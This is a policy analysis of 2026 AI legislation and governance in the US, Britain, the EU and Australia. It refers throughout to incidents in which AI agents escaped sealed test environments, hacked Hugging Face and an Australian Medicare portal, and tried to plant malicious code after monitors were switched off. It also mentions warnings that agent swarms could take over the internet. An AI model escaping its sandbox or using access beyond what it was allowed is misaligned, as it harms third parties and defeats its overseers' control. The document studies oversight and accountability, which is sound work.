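Hawley's answer was to change the statute. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of the hearing. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the fullest account of its terms:

- *Operators*, who run an agent, would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
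- *Developers* would face both kinds of liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.
- The US attorney general and the state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

The rule for developers would solve much of the intent problem. Every leading developer measures its models' hacking skills, so none could plausibly deny knowing about them. A case would then depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. In a case against OpenAI, a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to switch off the classifiers and the usual monitors and rely on one sealed environment. In a case against Anthropic, it would have to decide whether the company should have checked that its contractor had closed the internet connection.

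The "should have known" rule in the Taiwanese report sets a low bar for a crime. It is closer to negligence, which can cover an honest mistake, than to recklessness, which normally means ignoring a risk one is aware of. Before the hearing, Hawley had described a bill about *reckless* design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Murphy said that executives could go to prison, but a jury might hesitate to imprison someone for a badly configured test.

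A developer of open-weight models would be in a particularly difficult position because it knows that its model can hack and that users can remove most of the safeguards. If a court held that reasonable safeguards must still work after a model's weights are published, the bill could discourage American companies from releasing strong models openly, even though it does not mention open weights.

The bill could also make companies more secretive. Ohm's "confession" comes from long reports that OpenAI published about its own failures, and a company that expected a prosecutor to read such reports would publish less. Ohm pointed out that no law requires AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or an adversary exploits them. Without that requirement, criminal liability would give companies a new reason not to disclose these incidents.

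Ohm put more weight on civil law. He told the subcommittee that state *tort* law, under which people sue for harm, was flexible enough to cover AI agents. He urged Congress to adopt *strict liability*, which would make developers pay for damage their agents did, however careful the developers had been. Courts would then not have to decide what level of care was reasonable. Hawley had moved in this direction in 2025, when he and Dick Durbin of Illinois introduced a bill that would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

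Other Republicans on the subcommittee were less interested in new liability. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst talked mainly about staying ahead of China, while Ashley Moody asked witnesses about incident reporting.

### Security standards for agents

Two milder bills dealt with organisations that use or sell agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act, by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give NIST, the federal standards agency, a year to write standards for deploying agents securely. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the standards would cover checking what agents do, testing their reliability and keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter. Organisations would also keep a continuous, machine-readable inventory of their agents.

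The standards would be mandatory for federal civilian agencies and voluntary for most other organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and several other companies and groups supported the bill, which would create demand for security products.

Gottheimer said the bill would help companies see which agents were on their networks and "know exactly who's behind them". It would do this well for agents a company had installed itself, but Hugging Face was dealing with an outsider's agents, which would not have been in its inventory. Tamper-proof logs at OpenAI might have helped more, by preserving a record of the message board that its staff accidentally wiped.

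Warner's other bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents and assess their security. It appears to have developed from a discussion draft dated 29 June, before the Hugging Face attack. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes a framework largely about consumer choice and fair competition. Vetting sellers would help a business choose a safe agent, but it would not obviously apply to a research prototype that its developer never planned to sell.

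### The case for using existing law

Some opponents of new regulation think Congress has already passed the laws it needs. Trump said in September that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Witnesses and members argued the point in more detail at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, which Johnson (2026) covered in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

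Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws, such as the CFAA and the laws against fraud and theft, fall short before adding more. He also asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed completely by then. The delay is a real problem, but the CFAA supports his argument poorly because it is the law that fits these incidents worst.

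Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made the better argument that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", because people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. The law can require those people to take reasonable care. That standard doesn't require proof that an agent, or anyone else, intended a break-in, so the gap in the CFAA does not matter. The developers' own reports support his argument, since they describe monitors that staff had switched off and warnings that managers missed.

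Chilson wanted the FTC, which Ohm had also named as a possible enforcer, to act more aggressively. The agency can pursue "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception would be hard to prove for a secret test, because the company has usually promised the victim nothing. An unfairness claim fits better, but the FTC has to show substantial injury to consumers, and several of the break-ins did little measurable harm. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation and must instead obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

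Supporters of mandatory testing reply that penalties come too late. Morgan Plummer of ARI told the committee that Congress should require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber abilities before release, report serious incidents and give independent evaluators access. If an agent shut down a hospital's emergency room, as in Hawley's example, a court could award money to the families of patients who died, but only after the deaths had happened. The developer might also be unable to pay if the damage were large enough.

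This reply is only partly right, because penalties can also deter carelessness beforehand. A company that expects to pay for a break-in has a reason to check its sandbox, and it may know the weak points better than any official. Liability also doesn't require the government to judge whether a model is safe, which current tests cannot reliably show. But because a company can't lose more than it owns, the deterrent weakens as the possible harm grows.

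Liability also works poorly when an attack fails. When one of the British institute's agents tried to plant malicious code in a public project, the maintainer rejected it, so there was little damage to sue over. Under a testing or reporting law, officials could have acted on the attempt.

Victims also have to know that someone broke in before they can sue or complain to the FTC. Several of the year's victims learned of it only from the developer.

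## What AI companies offered and what industry opposed

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down worldwide. The heads of rival companies agreed with him within hours. At the end of the month, several of the same companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. OpenAI and Microsoft also published plans for mandatory government testing, but differed on how much say officials should have over a release. Investors, free-market institutes and smaller developers had objections.

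### The call for a slower pace

In a 3,800-word essay, Amodei wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and that progress would "still seem fast". He also wanted independent auditors to check companies' safety and countries to cooperate on rules, according to Isaac (2026) in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. He warned that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

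Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on social media. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours between the first and last statements from the four big laboratories.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier" in late July. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean controlling when models above a given level of ability are developed. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. Amodei, by contrast, called on the companies themselves to slow down.

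A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and companies that agree to release less could breach competition law. OpenAI had asked in June for "legal certainty" so that developers could work together on safety, but its examples were sharing threat intelligence and test methods, not agreeing to limit releases.

Musk's support was surprising because in May he had reportedly told Trump that even a voluntary government review could slow the technology too much. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer a slowdown run by companies rather than officials.

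It is hard to tell how much any company slowed down. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". That same day the company presented products meant to make its AI more independent. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published nine days after the executives' call, still listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. A company could therefore release models more slowly while its research sped up.

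Investors did take the call seriously. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised four things:

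1. to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. to have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls as well;
4. to give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing this work and receiving the auditors' reports.

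The first promise describes the summer's break-ins almost exactly. It also applies during training, so it covers the unreleased models that the June order on early access would have missed.

The checks are weaker because the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had deliberately left its usual monitors off and relied on a sealed environment. An auditor checking only whether that plan was working might have found nothing wrong until the agents got out. The auditor also reports to the company's own board, and none of the four promises includes a role for government testers.

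The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He seems to have meant that the executives' public word was enough, since he praised their "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology. He also compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). The comparison is poor because people can go to court when a government breaks its constitution, but the accord is voluntary.

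The promises might still turn out to have some legal force. A deception case by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had looked difficult because developers had usually promised nothing about their secret tests. But six companies have now said publicly that they will control their models and have outsiders check the controls. If one of them never hired an auditor, the FTC could argue that the company had misled its customers. The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to those customers, and an administration that favours self-policing may not want to bring the case.

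Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the accord after consulting the industry. Five days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton is presumably the promised overseer. If so, the work has gone to the intelligence community, which Representative Lori Trahan had wanted to keep out of it because the public can see so little of what that community does.

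Trump's adviser David Sacks and Amodei disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Sacks treated it as the end of the matter, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord's wording allows both views, since it says that turning the steps into law over time "may make sense".

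Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

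Pascal's point about the race is the hardest to answer, because the accord's four promises don't change what a company stands to gain by releasing a model first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on a plan that Basu says led to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. Altman did say, however, that he would delay OpenAI's share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

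Voters appear to want more than this. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards exist. The second figure is a less reliable measure of opinion about frontier models, because many people oppose data centres for other reasons, such as electricity prices.

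### OpenAI's two blueprints

OpenAI published its main proposal for a federal law on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on early access. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response.

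The company also wanted yearly outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and enforceable penalties. It opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harm. In return, federal law would preempt state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI's blueprint proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". A month later, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the company could have argued that its own rule did not require a report. Under the blueprint, outside experts certified by CAISI would also periodically assess how a company uses and monitors its strongest models internally, but an assessment might come months after a break-in.

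By 21 October, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI was citing its own failures in the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards. It asks governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, companies that host and run models, organisations that offer AI products, and users. It also wants governments to help modernise cyber defences and get advanced AI to defenders before attackers have equally good tools.

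Including hosting companies matters because they can monitor and cut off an open-weight model after its developer has lost control of it. The proposal also covers users, which makes it far broader than any of the bills in Congress and probably much harder to enforce.

The October blueprint deferred the question of pace, promising concrete proposals "soon". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which they offered as a starting point for shared safety standards.

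### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft, which did not sign the September accord, went further than OpenAI in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before release at the "true frontier", where a model's abilities may be new and its risks poorly understood. Companies would still run their own tests, and independent experts would check them, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows.

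The two companies differ most on what should happen after a test. OpenAI would leave the release decision to the developer. Microsoft wants test results to inform decisions about "what may proceed", and wants governments to keep authority over consequential decisions even when they rely on industry expertise. Congress would establish a graduated set of powers in advance. Officials could first ask for more information or testing, then set conditions on deployment, and in serious cases restrict a developer's access to computing power. This comes close to requiring a licence for the most dangerous models, and it would give officials the intermediate options that Commerce lacked in June.

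Microsoft also wants rules for AI that does AI research. People could still use AI to help with their research, but limits would tighten as systems became more autonomous. High-risk systems would need a tested "safety brake", outside the developer's model, that could pause or shut them down. Cloud companies and others would have to know who was buying very large amounts of computing power or special access to risky abilities.

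Anthropic said in June that it would accept a government veto if a statute set a fair process. Amodei added the slower pace and the independent auditors in his September essay. When he signed the accord, he told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

All three companies wanted more oversight than Trump did, and only OpenAI ruled out a power to block. Yet OpenAI was the developer most supportive of the Senate talks in September, where the draft included such a power. The draft would also have preempted some state laws, and OpenAI wanted that preemption, so its support for the talks does not show that it had come to accept a power to block.

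### Cost and delay

Investors probably worry more about delay than about paperwork. Share prices fell in September after a call for slower development, whereas the cost of an audit is small for a company raising $30 billion. Sacks raised the concern about delay in the spring, mainly because of the race with China.

OpenAI's plan contains the most careful reply. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, and if CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Clear thresholds would determine which updates needed a new test, so companies would not have to wait after every small change. Outside experts could test the model at the same time as CAISI.

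This protects companies well, but it protects the public only if CAISI has enough money. Congress could effectively end mandatory testing by cutting CAISI's budget, and developers would gain from each missed deadline. To address this, Congress could allow a short extension for models with signs of dangerous abilities. A company could also use up the time by handing over material slowly, so the clock could start only when CAISI has everything it needs.

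Uncertainty also hurts businesses. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June, and after the Pentagon ruling in September, the trade association CCIA complained that contractors were now unsure of their position. Businesses can plan more easily around a fixed review period, even the 45 days in Senator Mark Warner's bill, than around a phone call from the Commerce Secretary.

OpenAI's plan largely addresses the free-market James Madison Institute's warning about political misuse, because CAISI could only advise. Microsoft's plan would need what Anthropic asked for in June, such as published standards and a fair procedure, to address it. The institute preferred voluntary sharing before release, but that would have done little about the break-ins, since the agents responsible were mostly running inside the companies.

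### The shortage of government experts

Mandatory testing requires staff who can do it. The Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to examine companies' products. The FRONTIER Act would create an office to oversee developers but would not give it a budget. OpenAI warned lawmakers to be "realistic" about building a new institution and wanted CAISI to take on duties gradually.

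Governments have a better record than the objection suggests, since CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute were already testing frontier models before the summer. Governments also have resources that no private tester has, including classified intelligence and experts on nuclear and biological weapons. But CAISI's review of GPT-5.6 relied on OpenAI's technical staff staying in Washington to answer questions, and a mandatory system would have to work even when companies are less cooperative.

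OpenAI proposes giving CAISI permanent legal status, secure computers for classified tests and the freedom to hire quickly at competitive pay. Outside researchers could also serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. Microsoft argues that officials can use standards and practices that industry has already developed.

Both suggestions would make the testers more dependent on the companies they test. A researcher on a two-year tour may be testing models made by a former or future employer. Rules against testing that company's models would help, but there are so few leading developers that such rules would also leave some experts with little to do.

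Another weakness in OpenAI's plan is that it has no fixed start date. The requirement would begin once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", which might never happen if Congress doesn't fund it. Putting a start date in the law would press Congress to provide the money.

The shortage of experts is also a poor argument for leaving the work to private auditors, who are scarce too. The accord and the FRONTIER Act both depend on an auditing market that barely exists. OpenAI wants CAISI to certify assessors and give them grants, so private auditing would also need a capable public body.

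### Rules that shut out rivals

Critics have suspected large AI companies of wanting regulation to keep competitors out. Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency fits that suspicion fairly well, since a licence costs a new company proportionally more than an established one. The coalition that asked Trump to publish his framework in September made a similar charge about regulatory capture.

The bills would mostly burden the largest firms and give their smaller rivals a modest advantage. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the very largest developers would need a licensed verifier. A small developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would mainly have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, and one below the threshold would have no obligations. The Kill Switch Act exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

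Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill is the exception because it uses only a computing threshold. A start-up that trained one very large model would face the same testing programme and minimum fine as Google.

OpenAI's requests are mixed evidence on whether it mainly wanted to exclude rivals. If it had, it would presumably have kept asking for licences, but by 2026 it opposed any power to block a release. It also wrote that the law should not lock in "today's industry structure" and should cover only the most capable systems. Preemption of state laws would help small developers at least as much as large ones, because small developers have fewer lawyers to handle the laws of several states.

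OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and to stop buying products that rely on them for sensitive work. The security case is sound, but if CAISI has few testers and examines the most important models first, a smaller developer could lose government customers while it waits. Letting certified private assessors do some of the evaluations would reduce the problem, provided small companies could afford them.

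The October proposal to put security duties on hosts, product makers and users would also apply to companies that the bills do not cover. Microsoft's customer checks raise a similar concern, because a large cloud company can spread the cost of an identity system over more customers than a small one. The checks in Microsoft's plan would depend on risk, which should spare most ordinary customers.

The strongest evidence for the charge comes from the arrangements made without a law. When officials presented the testing framework at the White House in August, the guests included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). All five signed the accord in September, and Trump planned to consult the industry about who should oversee it. Smaller developers could not read the framework. A published statute with clear exemptions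 would treat them better, so their complaint is a reason to publish the rules.

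## Britain, the European Union and Australia

Most frontier models come from companies in the United States or China. Britain has Google DeepMind, which an American company owns, and the European Union and Australia have few developers of that size. By the autumn of 2026 the three governments had chosen different ways to influence models built elsewhere. Britain tests the models that companies agree to share. EU law lets officials order a model off the European market. Australia promised a regulator after an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal. None of the three could have kept Anthropic's models running in June, when American export controls led the company to switch them off worldwide.

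### The British measures of October

Most of the measures Britain announced on 12 October concern its own defences. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Ministers decided to extend that work. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute (AISI) are also planning for incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

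The legal measures are more tentative. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. The government promised only to "explore" strengthening it against AI risks, including loss of control, and to look at how organisations could report near misses. These reports would be useful because California and New York mostly require a report only after deaths or enormous damage. The government did not decide who would have to report near misses.

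Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called frontier AI "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power", according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026). He thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like the one on Australia's health system. Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the point about democratic power more directly in November, when he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

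That is an argument for legislation, because a government that can only ask for cooperation has little say over a company that refuses. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but he announced no duty that would make developers follow his advice: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

### What AISI can test

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on their goodwill, so it can test a model only while its developer allows it. The arrangement has worked well so far. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and it produced some of the best public evidence on Mythos Preview. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless think its early access is under threat.

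On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This wording suggests that British access to the models now depends on the US government as well as the companies. The White House framework was unpublished, so outsiders did not know whether it let developers share models with foreign governments.

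AISI itself does not want to become a regulator. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the same day, it proposed developing good practice with the industry, which could later inform formal standards, and wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It also acknowledged that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Most of the summer's break-ins happened at that stage, which is also when an outside tester most needs a company's permission to look.

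*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position as British calls for regulation grow. AISI depends on companies' goodwill, but its record gives little sign that it avoids embarrassing them. It published very unflattering results about Mythos 5, along with an account of its own botched test. The greater danger is that a company stops sharing with it. A legal right to test would help, although a developer could respond by keeping its strongest models out of Britain.

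### Burnham's proposed compact

On 30 November, days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed AI tools had enabled, Burnham called for an international agreement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
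- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves public purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines when Britain chairs it in 2027. Until then, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations by AISI. At his request, AISI published a letter warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The warning strengthens the case for oversight, but the problem it describes also limits the third guardrail, because experts cannot confirm that a safeguard works if nobody knows how to test it.

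The cyber bill would require organisations that run essential services, data centres and managed IT to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a frontier developer's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack if it noticed, but the developer would not unless it also ran one of those services. The bill does not yet cover government services, so it would not apply to a British equivalent of the Medicare portal. Ministers will table an amendment that commits them only to reviewing whether government services should be included.

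### The EU's duties for developers

The EU has already legislated. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The strictest rules are for models with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must:

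- evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer does not need permission to release the model.

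The reporting duty shares some of the weakness of California's. The act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights also counts. That might cover the theft of personal data, but many of the summer's break-ins would be doubtful cases. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is stricter. It gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

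The act also has a gap for unreleased models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could have argued that this excluded the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. That argument would have been harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

### The AI Office's powers

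The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office enforces the duties, and its powers become more intrusive in stages.

1. The office can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the running model or even its source code.
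3. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
4. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a required measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay €600 million.

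This process is orderly compared with the letter that Anthropic received in June. The Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change the amount. But the process is probably too slow for an emergency, and a recall cannot reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

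Companies objected well before any of these powers took effect. In July 2025, dozens of European chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were hurting Europe's competitiveness. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said there would be no pause or grace period, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. Meta refused to sign the code because it thought the code was legally uncertain and went beyond the act. The Commission replied that companies that choose not to sign must still comply with the act and should expect more requests for information.

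### Getting access to Mythos

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the three, but it got access to Mythos later than Britain. On 10 September 2026 Regnier confirmed that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which was testing it. Selected partners had received the model three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview by May and was running Mythos 5 in July.

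BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports five months of negotiations, which would mean they began in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The June export controls barred foreign users from the model for 18 days, which explains part of the wait but not the ten weeks after Lutnick lifted the controls.

The AI Office's new powers may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos, since they took effect five weeks before the announcement. Regnier, however, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The article doesn't give the terms of access to Mythos, such as how long it lasts or whether ENISA may publish its findings.

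ENISA can use the model to look for weaknesses in European systems, but it does not enforce the AI Act's rules on developers. Its access is more like that of a Project Glasswing member than that of an inspector. From August, the AI Office could have demanded an evaluation only if Mythos 5 was on the European market. That is debatable, because Anthropic supplied the model to a short list of partners. Even one European customer might be enough, because the act treats any commercial supply for use in the EU as making a model available on the market.

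### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia was planning AI legislation before it knew about the breach. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft, with a bill expected in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes his warning against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". But he also said that Australia was still "serious about attracting frontier AI investment". In the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, presented the standards as a way to ensure that such investment came on Australia's terms.

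The breach made the plan much more specific. The government was considering mandatory reporting the day after the breach became public, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator with power to impose "significant penalties". Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that every frontier company operating in Australia will have to allow independent evaluation of its models, maintain security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", and notify the government rapidly of incidents. The country's AI Safety Institute will do the evaluations.

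The second duty is potentially the most important, because it would cover internal research agents like the one that entered the Medicare portal. It will be hard to enforce because most of the development happens abroad, where Australian inspectors have no right of entry. The regulator will depend on companies wanting to keep doing business in Australia, and a developer with no business there could ignore the duty.

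The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, but several of the most striking ideas are only options for agencies to consider. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes one of them, a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company knew about a particular break-in, a requirement that is the main obstacle to using American hacking law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

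Critics raised several objections to the plan. Some Australian experts wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI under existing law, and Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had broken no law. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where people able to test models and investigate incidents would come from. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had described the country's cyber agencies as among the best in the world, but evaluating a frontier model takes different skills from defending a network. The government also kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether the recommendations fit the findings.

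The worry about investment also remains. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes how hard it is for the government to punish poor safety without driving companies away. Albanese responded to this worry in July by saying that rules would build public trust in AI. A moderate fine would probably not drive away a company that wants Australian customers or data centres, but criminal liability for its executives might.

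### Force, timing and reach

| | Britain | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None over developers; testing by agreement | Binding duties, with fines and recalls | Binding standards and penalties, once parliament passes them |
| Timing | AISI has operated since 2023; the cyber bill is still in parliament | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Bill expected in early 2027 |
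| Reach | Whatever developers choose to share | Models on the EU market, with an exclusion for research before release | Frontier companies operating in Australia, at every stage of development |
| Power over a release | None | Can restrict or recall a model already on the market | None announced |

AISI's early access to Mythos shows that a government can learn a lot without legal force if it has skilled testers and companies want their help. This approach works much less well with a company that does not want to be tested. The EU is better placed to deal with such a company because it has legal powers, but it still needs staff who can understand what the company hands over. Australia will need both legal powers and skilled staff, and so far it has announced more about the law than about the staff.

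### Depending on decisions in Washington

European and Australian regulators can keep a model out of their markets, but the June shutdown showed that none of these measures lets them make a developer supply one or stop the American government from cutting off the supply. Lutnick's order also treated foreigners as the risk, without distinguishing a hospital in an allied country from a hostile intelligence service.

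Foreign users were probably also the last to get Mythos 5 back. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) describes the users approved on 26 June as American organisations. Those organisations' foreign employees could use the model again, but partners based abroad presumably had to wait until the controls ended four days later, and nobody knew at the time how long the wait would be.

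EU and US law would conflict if the EU's AI Office demanded access to a model while the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it. The developer would have to risk either a European fine or American criminal penalties, and would probably refuse the request or leave the EU market. The EU can therefore inspect American models only while the US government allows it.

The American government has mostly offered reassurance. In July, for example, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch", a difficult case to make so soon after the shutdown. The FRONTIER Act would offer a firmer assurance by limiting when officials can restrict a model, but it would give the right to a hearing to the developer, not to its customers abroad.

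Albanese's warning about foreign monopolies also covers only part of the problem, because a foreign government can restrict several companies at once. A customer worried about one company can buy from another, but that helped only partly in June, because OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. A business could have kept working with OpenAI's older models, but access to the newest models from both companies depended on the same few officials.

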